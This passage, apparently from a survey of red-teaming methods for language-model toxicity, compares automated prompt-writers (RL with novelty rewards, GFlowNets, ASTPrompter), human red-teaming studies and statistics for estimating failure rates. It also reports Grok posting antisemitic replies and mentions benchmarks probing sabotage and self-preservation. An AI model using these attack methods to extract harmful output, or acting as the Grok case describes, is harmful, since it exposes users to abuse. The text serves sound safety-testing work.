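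R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

where y is the completion. The KL term measures how far the prompt-writer has moved from the original model, and −log π(x) is a bonus for randomness. B₁ is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against every prompt generated so far. B₂ does the same for meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and B₂ subtracts the cosine similarity between the new list and all the earlier ones. This similarity is close to 1 for two prompts that mean nearly the same thing.

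A prompt-writer that chooses at random among ten old prompts keeps getting the randomness bonus, but its novelty bonus shrinks with each repetition.

Hong and colleagues first had a small GPT-2 model add a few words to the openings of film reviews, which another GPT-2 then continued. The novelty rewards produced about the same share of toxic completions as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with much more varied prompts. On two models trained to follow instructions, they increased both the variety of the prompts and the share of toxic completions. The randomness bonus alone added little variety. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, added more but fell well short of the full method.

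The method did less well in later comparisons. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran it against Llama 2 7B Chat and found no successful prompts. The prompts were very varied, with an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.85, but variety alone is easy to achieve because a model that writes about anything at all will score well on it.

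Hong and colleagues reported 196 successes against the same target, but they used a different classifier, which gave high scores to several harmless replies. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, which may explain part of the difference. Tuning may also explain some of it. Hong and colleagues warn that the right weights for the novelty rewards can depend on the model and the task, and researchers testing a rival's method may not find them.

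### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Lee and colleagues changed the goal of training. They used a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the last column of the three-prompt example. Their reward is

R(x) = exp(average log-toxicity / β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ).

The first factor averages the logarithm of the scorer's toxicity probability over several completions of the prompt. The second factor is the prompt's probability under the original model and favours natural text. A small β concentrates the prompt-writer on the best prompts. If toxicity is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.8 for another, the first factor is 1.1 times as large for the better prompt when β is 1 and 3.2 times as large when β is 0.1.

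Training minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z stands for the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute Z directly, so the software learns an estimate of it along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly the proportional distribution.

β and γ were hard to balance. Because π_ref(x) is the probability of the whole prompt, long or unusual sentences are heavily penalized. In one example, two grammatical prompts had log-probabilities below −80 and a third had −26, although all three scored almost the same for toxicity. The researchers therefore added a second stage. They saved every prompt that passed fixed thresholds for toxicity and probability during the first stage, then retrained the original model to imitate all of them equally.

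Against Gemma 2B, a small assistant from Google, the first stage alone produced successful prompts 11.6% of the time, and the two stages together did so 85.2% of the time. A plain reinforcement-learning method reached 98.5% but wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt never worked on nine of ten other models, while the two-stage method worked on all ten, succeeding on 23% to 77% of attempts. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the two-stage method succeeded 62.7% of the time, with an average cosine distance of 0.68.

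Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed the need to estimate Z, which they blame for unstable training. They compare two prompts at a time with the loss

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If one prompt has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.3, the prompt-writer should produce the first three times as often. If it currently produces the first ten times as often, the loss is (ln 10 − ln 3)², or about 1.45. The new loss has the same ideal solution as the old one because on average it equals twice the variance of log π(x) − log R(x), and this variance is zero only when π(x) is a constant multiple of R(x).

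Two filters deal with faulty rewards. One ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be due to chance in the sampled completions. The other sets the reward to zero if the least probable tokens in a prompt are too improbable on average. Averaging only those tokens prevents common words from hiding a stretch of nonsense. Without any fluency rule, training with either the old loss or the new one produced no successful attacks, because the scorer gave scores of 0.2 to 0.3 to gibberish and the prompt-writing models converged on it.

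Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each method for a small Qwen2.5 assistant. They grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups, a measure they call unique attacks. It has an advantage over Self-BLEU and cosine distance, since failed prompts add nothing to it. These are averages of three runs:

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
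| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Reinforcement learning produced about 940 successes in three groups. Jailbreak-R1, a larger prompt-writer that other researchers had trained against several models, produced only about 75 successes, but nearly all were distinct. The number of groups depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one, so the researchers also checked coverage by training the target to refuse one method's prompts and then attacking it with another's. A target trained on the GFlowNet prompts still failed on 22.5% of the Stable-GFlowNet prompts, while one trained on the Stable-GFlowNet prompts failed on only 0.03% of the GFlowNet prompts.

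These results have a major limitation for anyone interested in harmless prompts. Kwon and colleagues first trained their prompt-writer on collections of harmful requests, and both GFlowNet studies used Llama Guard to judge replies from safety-trained targets. Several of the published prompts openly ask for help with crimes. The closest evidence on toxicity comes from Lee and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 and Dolly, an instruction-following model without strong safety training. These tests used a hate-speech classifier, and the first stage alone achieved high success and high variety.

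### ASTPrompter and likely prompts

Hardy and colleagues made the likelihood of the prompt central to their search. Their method, ASTPrompter, borrows from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find the most likely failures of systems such as self-driving cars. Each test starts with a harmless Reddit comment. The prompt-writer adds some text and the target, a base model, continues it, with three turns each.

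The reward for each turn is

R = α U(y) + ζ U(x, y) + γ × (1/n) log P(x | s),

where s is the text so far, x is the prompt-writer's addition of n tokens and y is the target's completion. U is Llama Guard 3's probability that a text is unsafe. The first term scores the completion, and the second scores the exchange as a whole, in case two harmless parts are offensive together. The third is the average log-probability of the added text under the target model, which is the negative of its log-perplexity. Suppose α and ζ are both 1 and γ is 0.25. A prompt with a log-perplexity one point higher is then worthwhile only if it raises the two unsafety scores by more than 0.25 in total.

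Training uses pairs of prompts instead of the raw reward. At each turn the prompt-writer produces two additions, the target continues both, and the reward decides which is better. Both branches then carry on, so a three-turn test yields seven pairs. For a better addition x⁺ and a worse one x⁻, the method computes

h = log[π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)] − log[π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)],

which measures how far training has shifted the balance towards the better addition. It then minimises (h − 1/(2β))². Because the target value for h is finite, training doesn't keep pushing the two apart for ever. With the researchers' β of 0.01, the value is 50, which still allows a very large shift. They generated new pairs throughout training, so the prompt-writer learned from the target's responses to its latest prompts.

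In the main test, both the target and the prompt-writer were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A lower log-perplexity means a more likely prompt.

| Prompt-writer | Log-perplexity of prompts | Unsafe completions | Unsafe exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Supervised training on RealToxicityPrompts | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Llama without further training | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

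According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter succeeds 5.1 times as often with inputs that are 2.1 times as likely, but the two numbers come from different comparisons. The first is with the supervised model, and the figures in the table give 5.3. The second is with AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains a prompt-writer on its own successful attacks. The 2.1 is per token, since e^(4.42 − 3.67) is about 2.1, so over 20 tokens the difference would multiply to a factor of about three million. ASTPrompter beats AdvPrompter on both measures. It also succeeds much more often than the supervised model and the untrained Llama, but its prompts are slightly less likely than the supervised model's and clearly less likely than Llama's. All the figures come from a single training run.

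The weight γ controls this trade-off. When Hardy and colleagues lowered it, the prompt-writer succeeded more often with less likely prompts. They also report that, within each method, more likely prompts tended to be more successful. These findings are compatible because changing γ changes which prompts the model learns to write, while the second finding compares prompts that one model has already written. The multi-turn design may also contribute to the second finding, since once a conversation has become abusive, more abuse is both a likely continuation and an effective prompt.

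That possibility matters because the reward doesn't require the prompt to be harmless. Its second term can even reward the prompt-writer for writing offensive prompts. In at least 18% of the exchanges, Llama Guard classified the whole exchange as unsafe but not the completion alone. Some of these may pair a prompt and a completion that are harmless separately but unsafe together. Others probably contain an offensive prompt, since the prompt-writer often turned to sex, swearing or divisive politics. None of the study's three main measures covers variety, so it is hard to tell how many distinct failures the 39% represents. A tester looking for innocent prompts should filter out those whose own toxicity exceeds a separate limit.

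The method also worked across models, but very unevenly. A prompt-writer trained against Mistral 7B drew completions with an average unsafe probability of 0.66 to 0.76 from each of four base models. For one trained against the much smaller TinyLlama, the average was only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same four. The researchers suspect that Mistral lacked safety measures in pretraining, but Mistral was no more likely than the other targets to produce unsafe completions. These success rates therefore depend much more on the prompt-writer than on the model under test, so a low rate is weak evidence that the target is safe.

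### Comparison with gradient search

Most of these methods need only the target's replies and a scorer, so an outside tester can use them on a commercial chatbot, whereas gradient search needs the target's weights. ASTPrompter does need the target's token probabilities, which it uses in its likelihood term. A tester without those could calculate the likelihood with an open model, but the result would no longer measure how likely the prompt is under the target.

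A gradient search starts again for each completion it targets, while a trained prompt-writer can produce thousands of prompts with little further computation. But training against Llama 2 7B Chat took almost 44 hours for the two-stage GFlowNet method and more than four days for reinforcement learning with novelty rewards. Spread over 10,000 prompts, 44 hours is about 16 seconds each. ARCA's successful searches averaged 11.5 seconds, but on a much smaller model. Zero-shot generation suits a quick first test because it needs no training, and Perez and colleagues usually found an instruction that produced the right kind of question within a few minutes.

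Prompts from a language model are usually more natural, but only if a constraint keeps them that way. Both GFlowNet losses failed without a fluency rule, which shows that a fluent model can quickly learn to write nonsense if it is rewarded for doing so.

Gradient search can find very strange prompts that a prompt-writing model is unlikely to try. Gradient search therefore has an advantage when a tester wants the target model to produce one particular sentence or suspects that only such a prompt will trigger that output. A prompt-writing model also reflects patterns in its training data, so it may write too few prompts about some groups or subjects. Perez and colleagues recommend generating very large numbers of questions and giving the model separate instructions for the subjects that matter.

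The investigator models of Li and colleagues combine some strengths of both approaches. To train an investigator, they ran the target on real prompts and taught the investigator to predict each prompt from its completion. They then used reward-based training with a penalty of λ log π_old(x | y) on strategies already found, where π_old is an average of the investigators from earlier rounds. One investigator can then propose fluent prompts for many completions without a new search for each. However, it needs the target's token probabilities, and the main tests covered harmful instructions and false statements, not abuse.

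### Agents that investigate a model

A prompt-writer usually sends one prompt and moves on, but an investigator agent can hold a conversation, read the replies and change its approach. In an early version of this, Perez and colleagues prompted Gopher to provoke the chatbot subtly, without being too toxic itself, and generated 4,000 conversations of up to eight turns per speaker with each method. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversations went on, and the more offensive replies the chatbot had already given, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. A test that stops after one reply would miss failures of this kind.

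Recent agents are much more capable, but their makers have mostly used them to test for problems other than toxicity. The four benchmarks that Anthropic released with Bloom cover delusional sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and a model's bias towards itself. *BLOOM-WILT* describes an auditor that revises its conversational strategy after each scored round. The auditor also changes how the target samples its replies, so that rare misbehaviour appears sooner. It beat the ordinary auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Because of the altered sampling, the failures it finds show what a model can say but not how often a user would see it.

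According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the research lab Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts for any behaviour a tester can describe in words, and calculates a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) widens the range of subjects by asking a model to write from the perspectives of many invented people, though it measures harmful answers to harmful requests.

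A tester could apply these designs to toxicity by describing abusive replies in the agent's instructions and limiting how openly the agent may ask for them. The closest published example is the category search by Rahn and colleagues, which includes sexist course names for a graduation party.

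## Combining automated search with human testers and other sources

Every automated search starts from something a person chose, such as a list of sentences, a scorer or a description of the behaviour to look for, so it will rarely find a kind of abuse that nobody thought to include. Jones and colleagues offered ARCA as an addition to existing tools because no single method can reliably find every failure. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google tests its models with a combination of human red-teamers, fixed tests, and automated attackers that can produce thousands of useful examples an hour.

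| Source of prompts | What it adds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | New kinds of failure; a sense of context, humour and dialect | Very odd prompts; failures that take thousands of attempts |
| Fixed prompt sets | The same test for every model and version | Abuse its compilers didn't foresee; long conversations |
| Automated search | Thousands of variations; prompts no person would try | Failures outside its instructions or invisible to its scorer |
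| Records of real use | What users really type, and how often | Anything that hasn't happened yet |

Fixed prompt sets are convenient, but they reflect their compilers' idea of who causes harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse such sets. The practitioners' view of risk led them to overlook who the user is, what the user is doing, and how a conversation develops over several turns. The researchers also note that most sets are in English, and that red-teamers still mostly think of a threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query. A set built on that view will contain few of the innocent prompts that lead to abuse.

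### What 324 crowdworkers found

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 people in the United States attacked Anthropic's early assistants 38,961 times. The researchers recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paying $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and 17 through Upwork, paying $20 an hour. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. This lack of diversity is a weakness in a search for toxic text, because people outside a group may not recognise an insult aimed at it.

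Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful. The researchers suggested topics but didn't define harm, and they asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and the researchers a labelled comparison. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Afterwards, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

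Workers didn't know which of 12 models they were talking to. There were four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). Two of the types used a preference model, a scorer that the researchers had trained on the workers' choices between replies.

| Type | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one example conversation | Baseline |
| Prompted | Saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | Little different from the baseline |
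| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model ranked least harmful | Hardest to attack, but often evasive |
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Learned in training to score well with the preference model | Harder to attack as size increased, by the preference model's scores |

The RLHF result is weaker than it looks because the trend with model size appears only in the preference model's scores, which the RLHF models were trained to do well on. The workers rated about 35% of all attacks as successful, and their ratings show no clear trend with size. The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger because the workers' ratings support it too.

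The result for the prompted models is a reason to be cautious about relying on fixed prompt sets. Anthropic had previously found that the same 14 examples made its models less toxic, especially the largest. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts in RealToxicityPrompts may have been less adversarial than people who could change their approach during a conversation.

The 38,961 attacks are less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so some workers saved time with a fill-in template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a type of attack missing from the published data, in which they asked the assistant to play a malevolent character.

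People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations with the largest prompted and RLHF models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. A success rate based on testers' own ratings therefore depends a good deal on who the testers are.

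### How instructions and working conditions shape the findings

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises, most of them at AI companies. Crowds with limited time tended to test risks that were easy to trigger, so harder ones may have gone untested. Subject experts had more time and examined different risks in more depth. Language models used as red-teamers depended on classifiers whose training data covered only certain kinds of offence.

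A later study with some of the same researchers, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), looked at the instructions themselves. It first examined 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others did not define what counted as harmful.

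The researchers then used a language model as the red-teamer. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's, and had a model rewrite each one for three areas of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, the attacking model wrote 100 prompts and revised them in response to the target's replies. With five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

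| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm / narrower category / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming one specific harm instead of a broad area raised success on psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7% but lowered it on harm to autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. The area of harm mattered almost as much as the target. In the statistical model, a typical difference between targets multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and one between areas multiplied them by 1.24. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

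The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence. They come from comparing just five original texts, which differ in many ways besides whether they include examples or definitions. The attackers were also models, and a person might ignore an instruction that a model follows closely. A success rate also doesn't measure variety, and examples could raise the rate simply because the attacker copies them.

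Even so, the study is good reason to publish the instructions with the results and to try more than one version. Feffer and colleagues argue that when an exercise finds few harms in some area, this is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. For toxicity, it seems sensible to give the full failure condition to the people rating completions and a looser brief to at least some of the people searching for failures.

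### People against machines

Hong and colleagues ran a small human test in which 16 people made 100 attempts in total and drew no reply scored above 0.5 from Llama 2 7B Chat. This is weak evidence that automated search works better than human testers. The participants were the researchers and their colleagues, and each had only five minutes. The automated search generated about 40,000 prompts in the same setup, and the researchers reported 196 successes, or roughly 0.5%. People succeeding at that rate would still have had a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 attempts. Many of the search's successes were also harmless replies that the classifier had misjudged.

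Other comparisons favour people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of a study that used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In that study, people succeeded more than six times as often as all the automated attacks combined against two defences, and did better against a third. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) lists HarmBench among the benchmarks on which automated attackers now find more failures than people, faster and more cheaply. Both comparisons use HarmBench, so the outcome probably depends on how skilled the people are, how much time they have, and which automated attacks and defences the researchers choose.

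The second paper points out that a benchmark fixes the harms and types of attack in advance. Automation outperforms human testers within those limits, but that result can't show whether the benchmark covers the harms a system causes once people use it.

Human testers and automated methods also miss different attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* that human testers often overlook unnatural prompts that gradient search finds. But people came up with tactics that automated methods hadn't produced by themselves, such as spreading a request over several messages, and these tactics then worked on many models.

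Their own experiments suggest that human testers will find the work harder as models improve. They ran more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target, using harmful requests from HarmBench and up to 25 attempts at each. They had first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. To measure general ability they used MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a and t are the attacker's and target's test scores as fractions, the typical relationship was

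logit(success rate) = 1.5 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.7,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). When the two are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 33%. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer is equivalent to a model scoring 0.898. By this formula, such a person would succeed on 62% of requests against a target scoring 0.80, but on only 14% against one scoring 0.95.

The forecast for human testers is speculative because no people took part in these experiments. It also treats a person as a model with a fixed score, whereas people learn from each attempt and share what works. Safety training matters too, since the early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers than the formula predicts. The gap may also matter less for harmless-looking prompts, such as an innocent request for a birthday poem that gets an insult in reply, because the tester doesn't have to outwit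 a model that recognises a bad request.

### A workable division of labour

Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, propose that people explore new areas of risk while machines test known ones at scale. In their system, an attacking model chooses and combines seven tactics during a conversation. The researchers drew these tactics from human testing and published research and described them in plain language.

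A tester might notice that a chatbot mocks a regional accent when asked for a school play. One example doesn't show whether the problem lies with plays, with that accent or with comic writing in general. A prompt-writing model can produce several thousand requests for plays, songs and speeches involving 40 accents, and the tester can sample the chatbot's responses to each request repeatedly. If the failures cluster on comic writing about poorer regions, the developer has a much better idea of what to fix.

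People then have to decide which flagged completions are insulting. They should write down the reason for each contested decision and, if necessary, amend the failure condition. Otherwise the automated search will keep returning the same disputed completions. Confirmed failures go into a fixed set that the developer reruns after every change. The developer should keep some of them out of training, because a model that has learned to respond safely to those exact prompts may still fail on similar ones.

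Records of real use can reveal failures that both human testers and automated search missed, provided that the developer has the right to read them and removes personal details. Reading them at random isn't enough, because if one conversation in 20,000 contains abuse, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 5% chance of seeing any. User complaints and a scorer's flags raise that chance, but users don't report everything and scorers miss veiled insults, so it also helps to look for indirect signs, such as users objecting to a reply or leaving abruptly. When a reviewer finds a new kind of failure, human testers and automated search can then look for more examples of it.

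The balance between human testers and automated search also depends on budget. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that their crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. A tester with a small budget will probably learn more from a few days with people who know the likely users than from thousands of hurried attacks.

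### The cost to testers and reviewers

Human testers and reviewers both have to read abusive text. Ganguli and colleagues took advice from people who had worked in content moderation. The researchers warned workers clearly about the material, let them choose topics they could tolerate and encouraged breaks. Only a small group from Upwork did the later review, which involved reading conversations other people had written. These reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. The researchers paid them by the hour because quotas can add to the stress.

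The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and some called the work fun. But the figures come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people. Anyone who found the work unbearable may have stopped before answering, and a short survey can't detect harm that builds up over months.

Automation reduces the amount of abuse that people have to write, but it can make what they read worse. In the earlier example of a scorer applied to 10,000 completions, a random sample of 200 would include about two toxic completions, while 200 flagged completions would include about 47. Feffer and colleagues report that checking the output of their simulations, in which all the attacks were automated, exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. The burden is probably heaviest for reviewers from the groups that the text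 attacks, whose judgment is also the most useful in contested cases. A developer can reduce it by hiding text until the reviewer chooses to see it, limiting daily hours and recruiting enough people that nobody has to read every slur about their own group.

### Filtering at run time

Jones and colleagues give several reasons to search for failures in advance instead of having a scorer check each completion before the user sees it. Such a filter blocks harmless text that the scorer misjudges, and these mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Checking takes time, which may be unacceptable when a model is directing a robot or a car. A search can also turn up failures that the score captures only in part. Hong and colleagues add that a system with a filter might have to generate many completions before one passes, and that sometimes none will.

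The objection about false alarms is the strongest. Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the scorer in the earlier example, which caught 90% of toxic completions and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. In a million completions, 1,000 of them toxic, it would block 900 toxic ones and almost 30,000 clean ones.

The computation needed to generate more completions is less of a problem. If the filter flags 3% of completions at random, the system needs about 1.03 attempts per reply on average. It needs many attempts only for prompts that nearly always fail, and it can decline to answer those. Rejection sampling in the Anthropic study was a form of filtering that used a lot of computation, since the model generated 16 replies each time. It was the most effective of the three safety measures, though some harmful replies still got through.

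A developer can use both a search before release and a filter. The search can find failures for the developer to repair in the model, which leaves fewer for the filter to catch, and the filter can stop some of the failures that the search missed.

If the same scorer guides the search and runs the filter at the same threshold, a search of the finished product will find no failures, because the filter has already removed every completion the scorer would flag. The tester should also search the model without its filter, and use a different scorer and human readers to judge what the complete system lets through.

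### Grok in July 2025

A system can also start to fail after testing has ended. On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler in public replies to users. xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to code between X and the chatbot, not the underlying language model. It said the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions it blamed included one to match the tone of the post and another not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

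If that explanation is right, even a thorough test of the model under its previous instructions would have examined a different system. Grok's prompts had changed too. They now included whole threads written by other people, some of them hostile, so a harmless question at the end of a thread was a different prompt from the same question alone.

A fixed prompt set is most useful when a developer changes a deployed system. The developer can rerun the set with the exact instructions, surrounding text and filters of the new version, then release the change to a small share of users and watch for a rise in flagged replies. A small test can catch a serious change. If new instructions made one in ten replies to hostile threads abusive, a sample of 50 replies to such threads would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one abusive reply.

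## Estimating how often a toxic completion will occur

A small risk becomes a near-certainty if a tester tries often enough. If each completion of a prompt has probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each completion has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of seeing at least one toxic completion is 1% with one sample, 63% with 100 and 98% with 392. Testing the same model and prompt, someone who draws one completion will probably record the prompt as safe, while someone who draws 392 will almost certainly record a failure.

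### When two success rates are not comparable

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, which covered two ways of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. The success rate was 31% for GCG, the gradient search, and 89% for generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings.

The success rates for GCG and generation exploitation measure different things. For GCG, the researchers optimised a string for each request and then drew one completion. For generation exploitation, they drew 392 completions per request, eight at each of 49 decoding settings. One scorer picked the most harmful completion, and a second decided whether it was a success. If each completion had just a 0.56% chance of success, taking the best of 392 would give a success rate of 89%. The comparison therefore can't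 show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings from its optimisation.

They then reran part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 completions at each of the 49 settings. The one-sample success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. To take an extreme example, if two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, both rates are 20%. If all ten succeed 20% of the time, the one-sample rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

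Repeated sampling can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered and at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once in 50 completions. The best attack in the original study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different scorer. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them was not a failure.

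Before comparing two success rates, a tester should check that these are the same for both:

- the prompts, or at least the population from which the tester drew them
- the number of completions per prompt, and the rule for choosing among them
- the decoding settings, including the temperature, the length limit and any standing instructions to the model
- the unit, which may be a completion, a prompt, or a goal that the tester pursued with many prompts

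The scorer's error rates also have to be similar for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a mismatch afterwards, because researchers hadn't kept detailed enough records. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of toxic completions and the number of samples for every prompt. If 3 of 100 completions are toxic, for example, a reader can estimate a 26% chance of at least one toxic completion in ten samples.

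### The elicitation probability of a prompt

The p in the formula is the prompt's elicitation probability, which depends on the model, the decoding settings and the failure condition as well as on the prompt. In 100 samples from each model, the political sentence that Goethals and colleagues tested produced 27 toxic completions from Llama and 3 from OLMo. Other prompts had the opposite pattern. The opening of a news item about a suspended teacher produced none from Llama and 24 from OLMo, and a sentence about a girl and her piglet produced 2 and 26. A list of the worst prompts for one model is therefore a poor guide to the worst prompts for another.

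These counts give rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for 27 in 100, and about 1% to 9% for 3 in 100. For rare failures, the standard error of an estimate from k samples is roughly 1/√(kp) as a fraction of the true probability p. Reducing that fraction to a tenth takes about 10,000 samples if p is 1%, and about a million if p is 1 in 10,000.

Picking the worst prompts from a long list biases their estimated probabilities upward. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and a tester draws 100 completions of each. About three of the prompts will produce five or more toxic completions by chance, so their estimates will be at least five times the true value. The tester should draw fresh samples for the prompts that stand out and report only the new counts.

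### Three measures of risk in deployment

A deployed model receives many prompts, each with its own elicitation probability. Anthropic distinguishes three ways to summarise them:

- the worst-prompt risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts
- the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the chance of any failure when the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

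The three can rank models differently. Here are three invented models that each receive 10,000 prompts:

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst prompt | Share above 10% | Chance of any failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at 50%, the rest at 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Every prompt at 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% | 63% | 1 |
| 100 prompts at 20%, the rest at 0 | 20% | 1% | Almost 100% | 20 |

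The first model has the worst single prompt but the fewest expected failures, and its developer has only one prompt to investigate. The second has no bad prompt but is still more likely than not to fail at least once. Anthropic also found in its experiments that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when no individual prompt was dangerous.

The worst-prompt risk and the chance of any failure both grow with the number of prompts, so they mean little unless the tester states that number. For a popular chatbot, the chance of any failure over a long period is close to 100%, so it no longer distinguishes a good model from a bad one. The expected number of failures, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, is more useful in that case.

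### Forecasting the worst prompt

A product may receive a million prompts for every thousand in its test, so the test probably misses the worst ones. Anthropic's researchers estimate how bad those will be by extrapolating from the worst prompts in the test.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. The score goes to infinity as p approaches 1.

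The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For a wide range of random quantities, the highest of a large number of values follows one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family. If the highest score has a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance that it exceeds a level ψ is

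1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β).

When ψ is high, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the chance is then −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. The same holds for a single prompt's score, since the chance that the highest of N scores exceeds a high level is about N times the chance that any one of them does. Dividing by N changes only the constant. So if S(ψ) is the share of prompts with scores above ψ, then for high scores

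log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints a minus sign before b in this last formula, but that doesn't follow from the line before it. To make a forecast, the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate Q(n) for the size of the deployment, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

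Suppose the fitted line puts the worst prompt in 100 at a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 at 1 in 10,000. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
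| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% |
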